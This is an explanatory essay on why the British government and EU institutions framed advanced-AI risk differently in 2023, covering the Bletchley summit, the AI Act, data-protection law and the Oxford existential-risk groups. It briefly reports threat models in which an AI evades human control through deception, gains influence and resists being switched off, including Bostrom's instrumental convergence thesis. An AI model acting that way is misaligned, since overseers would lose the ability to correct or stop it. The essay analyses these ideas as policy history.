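# Why Britain and continental Europe framed the risks of advanced AI differently

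## What did Britain and the continent each say about AI risk in 2023?

In 2023 artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject for heads of government. The American company OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months politicians all over Europe had to tell voters what might go wrong with such systems and what they planned to do about it. The British government came to speak mainly about the most powerful models, which it feared terrorists might use to build weapons and which, in the extreme case, might escape human control. Legislators in Brussels, who were halfway through negotiating a law on AI, spoke mainly about the people whom algorithms might be used to monitor, classify or reject. "The continent" here means the institutions of the European Union (EU) and its member states, which did not always agree with one another.

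### The terms

A framing is the choice of which harms, victims and remedies a public statement puts first. Frontier-risk framing focuses mainly on severe harm that the most capable models could cause, while rights framing focuses mainly on threats to legal rights such as privacy, equality and due process (the right to a fair procedure when an authority makes a decision about you). Most politicians used both in one speech, so the contrast lies in which concerns they put first and how much weight they gave each.

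Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. It is one conceivable route to an existential catastrophe, but people could also survive the damage from a smaller loss of control.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, counted then but does not now. The term entered policy through *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper published in July 2023. Its 24 authors included staff of research institutes, universities, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company. The paper started from foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. It defined frontier models as very advanced foundation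 models that "could possess dangerous capabilities", serious enough to put the public at severe risk. Its examples were models that might produce disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out unprecedented cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or let a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon.

The definition includes models that only "could" have dangerous abilities, so that rules would apply before anyone knew whether the next model had them. According to the paper, the models in use in mid-2023 did not yet appear to have such abilities. The paper gave three reasons for treating these models separately. Dangerous abilities can emerge in training without the developer predicting or noticing them. A developer cannot reliably stop users from misusing a model after release. Models also spread fast, through open release or theft, so safeguards at one company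 may have little effect.

Anderljung and colleagues also explained in a footnote that they avoided the phrase "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with its use in the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence that the European Commission proposed in 2021. In the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks. They meant frontier AI to be a narrower class of such models. Part of the difference in vocabulary between London and Brussels therefore came from a drafting decision and is little evidence of what anybody feared.

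The word "frontier" spread quickly. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), records that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded a Frontier Model Forum and that the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. It also records that critics thought rules for a few giant models would concentrate power and direct effort towards speculative dangers. Anderljung helped to write both the white paper and the history, so the history is not a neutral assessment of the idea, though both names are public fact.

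### The British turn

Before 2023, official British worries about AI looked much like continental ones. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing": biased algorithms, data protection, and the market power of a few technology companies. But Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the United Nations in 2019 whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators", and a section at the end of the National AI Strategy of 2021 proposed future work on catastrophic risks. Little policy came of either. As late as March 2023, ministers said in a white paper on AI regulation that it was premature to regulate foundation models. "The British turn" refers to the shift from that position to frontier-risk framing between April and November 2023.

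On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), was about "safe and responsible" AI and governance for "the next technological frontier". The word "frontier" was still a figure of speech here and did not yet name a category of AI.

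Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. The statement, quoted in the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same three chief executives signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Leaders of Meta, the owner of Facebook, did not. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, which made it easy for people with quite different views to sign. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that institutions should be in place before the danger arrives, noting that the public had not thought about pandemics before COVID-19. He also named misinformation and malicious use as risks already facing governments.

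Sunak shared the statement on Twitter and said the government was "looking very carefully at this". STV News, in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, also reported his remarks to broadcasters, in which he used "existential risk" as a synonym for the dangers in the statement and sought to reassure people who had heard about them. He was responding to a news story more than setting out a doctrine. Two weeks later, at a technology conference in London, an interviewer asked him about existential risk. According to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, he spoke first of jobs and misuse, and only then of very significant risks "that some would call existential". The government had by then announced that it would host an international summit on AI safety in the autumn.

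The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published at the end of October for the summit, gave the fullest official account of the risks. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Unlike the definition used by Anderljung and colleagues, this one did not include danger, so the paper had to argue for each risk separately.

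"Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI" grouped the risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control, in that order and without ranking them numerically. Societal harms covered degraded information, labour market disruption and bias. Misuse covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and deliberate disinformation. The paper was more confident about some of these risks than others. It said researchers had already found bias in existing systems, and that frontier AI would almost certainly continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. But it judged that existing systems had so far had a limited effect on biological and chemical security, and noted that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to that risk.

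The UK government described two ways people could lose control of AI. They might hand over one decision after another because the machine is cheaper or better, until the economy depends on it and taking control back costs too much. Alternatively, an AI system might itself act to gain influence. It would need a disposition to do so, which could come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals its developers never intended, and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. Existing models showed early signs of some relevant skills, such as manipulation, but no system could yet survive and copy itself on the internet unaided. Even a system that could do these things would need power over something like military or financial systems to cause a catastrophe. The government called this a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and reported that many experts thought it very unlikely while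 many others took it seriously.

The paper described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in the technology that would deny future generations its benefits. Someone who read only this paper would be unlikely to guess that Britain had put extinction at the centre of its discussion of AI risk. A note at the front says that the paper does not represent government policy.

The discussion paper opens its account of risks with harms to society, but the prime minister's accompanying speech listed weapons first. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) told an audience at the Royal Society on 26 October that the government's reports contained "a stark warning". He then listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, crime (cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse) and finally, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", complete loss of control to a superintelligence.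 He also read out the extinction statement. He mentioned bias once, much later, when describing the work of a new AI Safety Institute (AISI, which the next government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). The order in which the head of government listed these risks, on camera, is better evidence of a frontier-risk framing than anything in the paper.

Yet Sunak also said that losing control of AI was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very grave if it did happen, and because the developers themselves were giving the warning. He did not propose a law. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", he said, arguing that nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. Instead, the government would build up its own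 capacity to test models and rely on the companies to grant access to them.

Some people in Britain disliked the emphasis. The day before the speech, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge complained at a public discussion that the summit's agenda left out the power of a few firms to dictate the terms of the economy, Computer Weekly reported in *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. In this comparison, "Britain" therefore means the British government.

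### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland and the Netherlands were among the 28.

The declaration includes both framings. It begins with human rights and with AI in housing, employment, education and justice, then moves on to fairness, bias, privacy and data protection, and describes all of these as "critically important". It turns to frontier AI only after that, recognising a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", naming cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, and mentioning "issues of control". It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

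This is weak evidence of agreement, because a text that so many governments can sign includes only what none of them objects to and doesn't show what each would put first when speaking alone. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the summit's first day and wrote about it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Martin found "a very polite but fundamental disagreement", which the summit did not settle, between people who feared for the survival of the species, optimists who thought the downsides mild, and a middle group, including Martin, who saw a set of separate and manageable security problems. Martin thought well of the event overall but judged that Sunak's messaging had faltered on this issue, as Sunak tried to take a remote threat seriously without frightening people.

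### Brussels in the same months

On 11 May, nineteen days before the extinction statement, two committees of the European Parliament adopted their amendments to the AI Act by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* is a good example of rights framing because it describes specific harms. The members wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places, software that predicts crime from a person's profile or past behaviour, systems that sort people by ethnicity, religion or political orientation, and emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools. The victims are people in identifiable situations, such as a traveller at a border, an employee, a pupil or a suspect. The remedies are also legal, including a stronger right for citizens to complain about an AI system and to receive an explanation when a high-risk system has significantly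 affected their rights.

With ChatGPT in mind, the committees also added duties for the providers of foundation models, who would have to assess and mitigate risks to fundamental rights, health, safety, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers would also have to enter their models in an EU database. The committees described the risks of this technology, which would soon alarm the British government, in terms they already used.

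The full Parliament endorsed its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its president, Roberta Metsola, spoke at the press conference of "EU values such as privacy and respect for fundamental rights", according to *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That same month Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, answered the extinction statement more or less directly in a BBC interview. Global Government Forum reported in *AI could deny vulnerable citizens public services, fears EU chief* that she considered the annihilation of humanity unlikely, but discrimination a high risk wherever a bank used AI to decide on a mortgage or a local authority used it in social services. Vestager said people should not lose out because of their gender, colour or "postal code".

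The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, came closest to the British way of talking about AI when she spoke at the Bletchley summit. *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023) compares AI with nuclear physics, which had produced both energy and the bomb, and uses the term "frontier AI". She had already repeated the warning about extinction in her State of the Union address that September. She differed from Sunak on the remedy, telling the summit that public authorities "must put in place binding principled rules" and must have powers to intervene where self-regulation fails. She proposed a European AI Office to enforce common rules for the most advanced models in all 27 member states.

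Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December, after a final round that lasted 37 hours, according to Breton (2023) in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*. The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* says the deal bans certain uses, requires an assessment of how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, and sets fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. It also covers general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable of them. Their developers would have to evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, secure them against intruders and report serious incidents to the Commission. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended largely the same precautions for frontier AI, but European politicians explained the law differently.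 The Parliament's release does not mention extinction. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said that the law put "rights and freedoms" at the centre of the technology's development, and von der Leyen, in the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, praised it for concentrating on "identifiable risks".

The British government warned of graver dangers than EU legislators did, yet it chose a lighter remedy than their binding law on more everyday risks. Sunak's position is defensible, since a government that is very unsure about a rare catastrophe may sensibly seek information before it legislates. But Ritchie and colleagues quote Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, calling Sunak an "inaction man" who had told the public of risks that "could end our way of life" and then declined to act. Whoever was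 right, an explanation of the British turn must account for both the talk of catastrophe and the reluctance to regulate.

### Three tests for an explanation

Commentators have attributed the contrast to many causes, including legal tradition, Brexit, and the presence of particular institutes and companies. Three tests help to separate these explanations, most of which sound plausible on their own.

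The first test of a supposed cause is whether it came before the effect. Sunak announced the summit in June 2023 and *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July, so the published paper cannot have prompted the summit. It may well have supplied the name for what the delegates discussed, though, and its authors may have been talking to officials earlier. Long-standing causes pass this test too easily. DeepMind dates from 2010 and the Brexit vote from 2016, so both pass, but neither date explains why the turn came in 2023 rather than 2018.

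The comparison test is harder to pass. It requires the proposed cause to be absent where the outcome was absent. If France had the same cause and its government did not adopt frontier-risk framing, that cause cannot have been enough by itself, though it may still have mattered in combination with something else. With so few countries, which differ in dozens of ways, a comparison is better at ruling out simple explanations than at proving one.

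The last check is whether minutes, appointments, drafts or participants' recollections show the cause at work. This evidence is the most direct, but it needs the most care because participants tend to exaggerate their own role and officials seldom write down why they changed their minds. A gap in the record is only weak evidence against an explanation.

The release of ChatGPT can explain why Britain and the continent both had so much to say about AI in 2023, but not why they said different things. The timing fits, since OpenAI released it about five months before the British turn began. There is also evidence that it influenced British thinking. In the March white paper, ministers acknowledged that foundation models might call for a change of approach, and Ritchie and colleagues credit the chatbot with galvanising concern that the existing approach might be insufficient. But people on the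 continent were using the same chatbot, and members of the European Parliament also reacted to it, writing duties for "foundation models like GPT" into their draft in May. Explaining the difference requires a factor that was present in London and missing, or at least weaker, in Brussels, Paris and Berlin.

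## Why did continental law start from rights?

Lawyers usually explain the contrast between Britain and the EU by legal tradition. On this view, members of the European Parliament talked about border guards and job applicants because their countries had spent half a century arguing about what computers may do to people, and legislators turn first to the tools they know. This explains the continent quite well but Britain less well, because Britain had most of the same laws.

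### From human dignity to data protection

West Germany adopted its constitution, the Basic Law, in 1949, four years after the end of the Nazi regime, which had sorted people into categories and murdered them. The Basic Law begins with the words "Human dignity shall be inviolable" and places dignity ahead of every article on how the state works. It also protects dignity unusually well. The basic rights bind parliament as well as officials and judges, the Federal Constitutional Court can strike down a statute that violates them, and no majority in parliament may abolish the principle of dignity.

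The court applied this principle to computers in 1983. The federal government was planning a census, and parliament had allowed officials to check the answers against local population registers and pass some of them to other authorities. Opponents organised a boycott and challenged the law before the court, which suspended the census in April and ruled on 15 December. The judges derived a new right to informational self-determination from human dignity and the free development of one's personality. Under this right, individuals in principle decide who may use their personal data and for what.

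The judges argued that people who cannot tell what others know about them cannot act freely. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a protest may stay at home, and a democracy needs citizens who are willing to take part. The judges added that no data was trivial any longer, because a computer can combine harmless details into a profile. They let most of the census stand but struck down the rules on matching and passing on data, and the count finally took place in 1987 under a new law. After the judgment, German authorities that wanted personal data needed a statute that named the purpose, kept the intrusion proportionate and included safeguards.

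In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a French government project, code-named SAFARI, to link the files that different departments held on each citizen through a single identification number. The outcry led parliament to pass a law on computing and liberties, dated 6 January 1978, which requires that information technology serve the citizen and not harm human identity, human rights or privacy. It barred judges from assessing a person's behaviour on the basis of an automated profile, and barred authorities and companies from making a decision about someone on such a profile alone. It also gave people the right to learn the reasoning behind automated processing used against them and to challenge it.

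EU legislators carried the French rule on automated decisions into a directive in 1995 and then into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Article 22 lets people refuse to be subject to decisions made by machines alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. By then data protection was also a constitutional right across the EU. The Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, opens with dignity, as the Basic Law does, and has separate articles on private life and personal data. Regulators enforce these rules. Even *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (Mei and Sag, 2025), which is sceptical of the EU's talk of rights, acknowledges this, mentioning a French fine of 50 million euros for Google and a separate fine of 20 million pounds for British Airways.

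This tradition made it easier to talk about discrimination than about catastrophe. A lawyer trained in it asks who is affected by a system, what it decides about them and how they can object. These questions suit a system that screens welfare claims, but they are less useful for a model that might one day help someone start a pandemic, because that harm has no identifiable claimant yet. Judges can still extend rights law to future harms if they want to. In March 2021 the same German court held that parliament had violated young people's freedom by leaving too much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030.

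### The precautionary principle

The other continental tradition that commentators often cite is the precautionary principle. It began in West German environmental policy in the 1970s and entered the EU treaties in 1992. The European Commission explained in 2000 that the principle lets authorities act against a possible danger before scientists have settled how large it is, if a scientific assessment gives reasonable grounds for concern and the measures are proportionate.

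Although this principle should have pushed the continent to worry about uncertain catastrophes, it was Sunak who argued this way in 2023, when he wanted to prepare for a loss of control that some experts thought would never happen. The European Commission had been more selective about which risks deserved a law. It wrote in its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the AI Act proposal of April 2021 that it had limited its list of high-risk uses to systems whose dangers had already appeared or probably soon would. Precaution may help explain why the EU was willing to write binding rules early, but it does not explain well which harms the EU chose to address.

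### What Britain had instead

Britain's constitution consists of statutes, court judgments and political customs rather than a single document. Under its central rule, parliamentary sovereignty, Parliament can make or repeal any law, and no court may set an Act of Parliament aside. The Human Rights Act 1998 works within that rule. It lets people rely on the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts, and judges must read statutes in line with the Convention wherever they can. Where they can't, they may declare a statute incompatible, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it. The German court could declare a statute void if it conflicted with a basic right.

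This contrast is easy to exaggerate. British lawyers helped to draft the Convention, and Britain ratified it in 1951 and remains a party to it. Parliament passed a Data Protection Act in 1984. Britain applied the GDPR as a member of the EU, and the British regulator used it to fine British Airways. After leaving, Britain dropped the Charter but kept the GDPR in domestic law, including Article 22, which Parliament relaxed in 2025.

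British people had also seen algorithms cause the kind of harm that worried the European Parliament. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. That same month, school leavers protested against exam grades that an algorithm had lowered, and ministers withdrew the grades. A British prime minister who wanted to present AI chiefly as a threat to rights would have had plenty of law and examples to cite.

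The British constitution left the government freer to choose which AI risks to address. Ministers can make policy with a speech, a summit or a new institute, none of which needs an Act of Parliament. The European Commission has less freedom because its main power is to propose laws. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree to those laws, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul them if they breach the Charter of Fundamental Rights, so officials have to consider the Charter from the start of drafting.

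### How the inheritance entered the AI Act

In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published its advice in April 2019, after more than 500 comments on a draft. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. In a communication in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168*, the Commission noted that the experts drew in particular on work by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and by a standing group on ethics.

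The experts' guidelines include a short passage on possible long-term concerns, but the Commission went on to define AI narrowly, as a set of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who sat on the expert group and taught at Oxford, saw this narrowness as a merit. He thought that leaving out notions such as artificial consciousness helped to avoid "sci-fi speculations about AI", according to Lingevičius (2025) in *Fortifying Digital Europe*.

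The Commission then turned the guidelines into law. It consulted the public in 2020, received 1,215 contributions and found that most respondents favoured rules based on the level of risk. It considered options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. Its internal scrutiny board issued a negative opinion on the first assessment of these options in December 2020 and approved a revised version the following March. The Commission settled on binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The requirements cover data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. The Commission wrote that it had derived them from the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out.

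The proposal sorted uses of AI into tiers:

- The Commission wanted to ban a few uses outright because they violated EU values. These were manipulation by subliminal techniques, the exploitation of children or disabled people, social scoring by public authorities, and live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions.
- High-risk uses were legal, but only if the system met the requirements before anyone sold or used it. They included safety components of products such as machinery and medical devices, along with a list of stand-alone uses in fields such as employment, education, policing and the courts.
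- For some other systems, such as chatbots, the only duty was to tell people that they were dealing with a machine.
- The Commission added no new obligations for everything else.

To justify the rules, the Commission went through the Charter article by article, citing dignity, private life, personal data, non-discrimination, equality between women and men, free expression, free assembly, and a fair trial. It also admitted that the rules would restrict the freedom to conduct a business and the freedom of science, which are Charter rights too.

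The proposal's legal basis, however, was the EU's internal market. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national rules for the sake of that market. The Commission called the functioning of the market the proposal's "primary objective". It warned that some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and that differing national rules would make it harder to sell AI across borders. It relied on the treaty article about personal data only for specific data protection rules, chiefly the limits on live facial recognition by police.

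The market basis brought with it a method that the EU had used for decades on toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set out in general terms what a product must achieve, and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The manufacturer checks the product against the requirements, sometimes with an independent inspector, and may then sell it in every member state. Gikay (2024), in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK’s incrementalism*, argues that the EU adopted its rigid risk classes largely to stay consistent with this body of law. The memorandum supports this reading, since the Commission wrote there that it classified systems by their intended purpose "in line with existing product safety legislation".

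That choice caused a problem in 2023 because GPT-4, unlike a toy or software that marks exams, has no single intended purpose. The 2021 design had no obvious place for it, and legislators later had to add separate rules for general-purpose models. A law that locates risk in a system's use directs attention to the people subjected to it. The British government instead located risk in the model's capabilities, which directs attention to what the most capable model might do, whoever uses it.

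### A hiring tool in the tiers

Suppose an employer buys software that reads applications, scores the written answers and lists people to interview. None of the bans in the 2021 proposal applies to it, but recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. The final wording of that entry, quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Computer Says You’re Hired, Fired, Promoted*, includes systems used "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes almost exactly this tool and classifies it as high-risk because the score materially influences who gets an interview. In a similar example, the Commission counts the system as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because it could push women or disabled candidates down the list.

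The company that makes the software therefore has to examine the training data for bias, document how the system works, and design it to keep logs and allow human supervision. It then has to assess whether it has met these requirements. For hiring tools, the proposal let the company do this itself, without an outside inspector. The company also has to enter the tool in a public EU database and report serious incidents. None of these duties applies yet, because the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

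Small changes to the software can move it to a different tier. If it only schedules interviews, the final Act exempts it, because scheduling is a narrow procedural task that does not affect who gets the job. If an applicant uses it at home to improve a CV, recruitment rules do not apply, because the employer has no control over it. The 2021 proposal would have allowed software that tries to read applicants' emotions through a camera during a video interview, subject to the high-risk requirements and a duty to tell the applicant. The final Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, and the Commission takes the ban to include recruitment.

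The same underlying model could power all of these tools. Although the 2021 proposal referred to the Charter, it gave a rejected applicant no right to complain or to receive an explanation. The applicant would have had to rely on the GDPR, whose Article 22 applies only if no human took a real part in the decision. In 2023, the Parliament pressed for individual remedies.

### Rights as a means to something else

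Mei and Sag see a pattern in gaps of this kind. They argue that the EU regulates AI to manage risk, slow down disruption and keep its institutions stable, and that rights are instruments for doing so. They disagree with a view they trace mainly to the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose book *Digital Empires* (2023) describes the EU's approach to technology as driven by rights and centred on people. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation* describes it similarly, and adds the aim of shifting power from large technology companies to users and smaller firms. Mei and Sag think this view takes the language of EU laws at face value.

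Mei and Sag argue mostly from history. They say that laws generally respond to circumstances more than to ideals, and that Europe had many rival states in a small space. Since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, those states have kept the peace by balancing one another's power. Rights also first served to contain conflict, for example between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century France. On this view, AI could upset the balance again, so the EU contains it, using the language of rights because every member state can accept it. Mei and Sag then compare EU and American law in five fields, from privacy to misinformation. They concede that Europeans have extensive and enforceable privacy rights, but trace these to the memory of Gestapo informers and post-war secret police.

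The Westphalian part of this argument is too broad to be much use here. Britain was a leading player in the European balance of power for centuries, including in Mei and Sag's own account, so the same history should have produced the same outlook in London. A comparison with the United States also cannot show what separates Germany from Britain. The history of privacy seems to support the view they are attacking. If Europeans wrote these laws because they remembered what secret police had done to people, then the point was to protect people. The German judges said openly in 1983 that the new right served democracy as well as the individual, and a right can benefit society without being a pretext.

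Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”*, argues more precisely that the Commission is creating a market, drawing on Commission documents and interviews with experts. In Paul's account, AI was unfamiliar and hard to define, and the language of risk allowed officials to outlaw a few uses as offences against European values, control some tightly, at least on paper, and leave the rest alone. The result was something like a trademark for European AI. Parts of the memorandum fit this account very well. In them, the Commission predicted that rules would raise trust, that trust would raise demand, and that a single market for AI would "likely flourish".

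Other researchers have found the same motive across a larger set of documents. Krarup and Horst (2023), in *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making*, counted about 1,500 official EU documents that mention AI, the earliest from 1977, and read 27 of the recent ones closely. They concluded that the single market was a fundamental and overlooked driver of EU policy on AI. But they also concluded that officials saw ethics and the market as supporting each other, and that the two were impossible to separate.

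The best reply to the market account is that the EU had little choice of legal basis. It has no general power to legislate on human rights, so a broad law on AI had to be a market law. The Commission's lawyers knew that a court could strike down a law without a real market purpose, because in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising that was really a health measure presented as a market one. They would have stressed the market in 2021 whatever the politicians wanted. The proposal's first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, gives the internal market as the purpose of the regulation and then lists health, safety and fundamental rights as "overriding reasons of public interest".

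The contents of the proposal are better evidence of motive than its legal basis. The proposal regulated AI used by police forces, asylum officials and courts, which someone who only wanted customers to trust European software would have had little reason to do. A ban on live facial recognition takes a market away from the companies that sell it. The wish for a common market also does not explain which harms the proposal put first, since a fear of engineered pandemics would have justified common European rules just as well. Paul and Gikay explain convincingly why the EU passed one regulation for all its members and why it looks so much like the law on toys. But explaining why it protects job applicants and suspects in particular still requires the Charter and the fifty years of data protection behind the regulation.

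### How much this explains

The timing fits a legal explanation well on the continent. The age of the legal traditions proves little, but the AI Act proposal was already nineteen months old when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Members of the European Parliament had a half-finished law about fundamental rights, so it was natural to add foundation models to it. The British government had no such bill. But British constitutional law cannot explain Britain's sudden turn, because it was the same in November 2023 as in March, before the turn, and as in 2018, when the House of Lords committee sounded much like Brussels.

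Comparison with other countries weakens the explanation further. The Dutch constitution forbids judges to review whether Acts of Parliament are constitutional, which puts the Netherlands closer to Britain than to Germany. Yet Dutch politicians came to see algorithms as a matter of rights, especially after the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, in part by using software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. In 2020 a court in The Hague relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, to stop another system for detecting welfare fraud. The United States has a written constitution and very powerful courts but, as Mei and Sag point out, no general federal law on data privacy. Strong constitutional review therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to frame AI in terms of rights.

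The documentary record for the continent is strong. It runs from the French law of 1978 to Article 22 of the GDPR, and from the expert group's guidelines to the requirements in the proposal. Member states also made the connection. In comments on the draft that the Council of the EU (2021) circulated, Belgium reminded its partners that Article 22 was "also important".

Britain's constitution let Sunak act quickly, but the record suggests that it did not determine which risks he focused on. He could announce a summit, a taskforce and an institute within months, while the Commission took three years to go from an expert group to a proposal, and the EU took another three to turn the proposal into law. He could have used the same freedom to hold a summit on algorithmic discrimination. The reasons he gave for his policy were developers' warnings and the state of scientific knowledge.

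## Did Oxford, Cambridge and effective-altruist networks bring extinction risk into government?

Sunak's warnings in 2023 repeated arguments that philosophers at Oxford had been developing for almost twenty years. By then Britain had two university institutes that studied how humanity might end, a research centre on the governance of advanced AI, and a charitable movement willing to pay for such work. Several journalists and campaigners concluded that these groups had brought extinction risk into government. They supplied much of the vocabulary and some of the staff, but it is harder to show that they changed ministers' minds, because they had been trying for years with little effect on policy.

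### Oxford's argument and who paid for it

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history of the institute in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, calling it an epitaph and warning that it is neither unbiased nor complete. In its early years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly with EU money. Its focus shifted to AI almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing and became a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*.

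Bostrom first argued that intelligence and goals are independent, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. A machine could be far better than people at planning and still pursue a goal that people would find worthless or horrifying. He then argued that almost any goal would give a capable machine reasons to stop people from switching it off, to gather resources and to keep its goal unchanged, because doing so would help it succeed. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. Together, the two claims imply that a superintelligent machine could become dangerous without anyone intending it, unless its designers had found a way to prevent this.

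They do not imply that anyone will build such a machine, or that it would be a single agent with a goal of its own. Eric Drexler, who also worked at FHI, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that engineers seldom need an agent, and that a large set of specialised AI services could provide most of the benefits with less of the risk.

FHI's moral argument explains more about the framing than its technical argument does. If humanity dies out, every later generation is lost along with everyone now alive. Bostrom concluded that even a small cut in the probability of extinction could matter more than large and certain benefits to people today. Philosophers now call this priority longtermism. Anyone who accepts it will probably rank loss of control above a biased hiring tool, even if loss of control is very unlikely. The obvious objection is that nobody knows these probabilities, so multiplying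 a guess by an enormous number of future lives gives a large but unreliable figure. Toby Ord, another philosopher at FHI, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years was one in six. He put the chance of one caused by AI with the wrong goals at one in ten, higher than for any other single danger. Ord said these were rough personal judgements.

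For a decade FHI was small and short of money. Its income up to 2016 came to little more than £4 million. About 60 per cent came from an Oxford school endowed by the British computing author James Martin, another 20 per cent from Amlin, a reinsurance company, and the rest from private donors. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models might bring down the whole industry. The sums grew after *Superintelligence* was published. In 2015 FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on better ways than the precautionary principle to make decisions under deep uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

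Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with the resources available. Part of the movement gives priority to existential risk. Ord and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had brought the movement's ideas together, and Sandberg describes substantial exchange between the movement and FHI.

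Bostrom published his book before the largest grants arrived, and donors paid more for FHI's growth, to about 40 staff just before the pandemic, than for the ideas. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), the most hostile account of the British turn, instead says that Silicon Valley billionaires bought respectability for a set of fringe ideologies, whose followers then "captured Westminster". FHI's lack of power over its own faculty also makes the claim of capture less plausible. It never spent a large part of the 2018 grant because Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy restricted its hiring and in 2020 froze both hiring and fundraising. The university closed FHI in April 2024.

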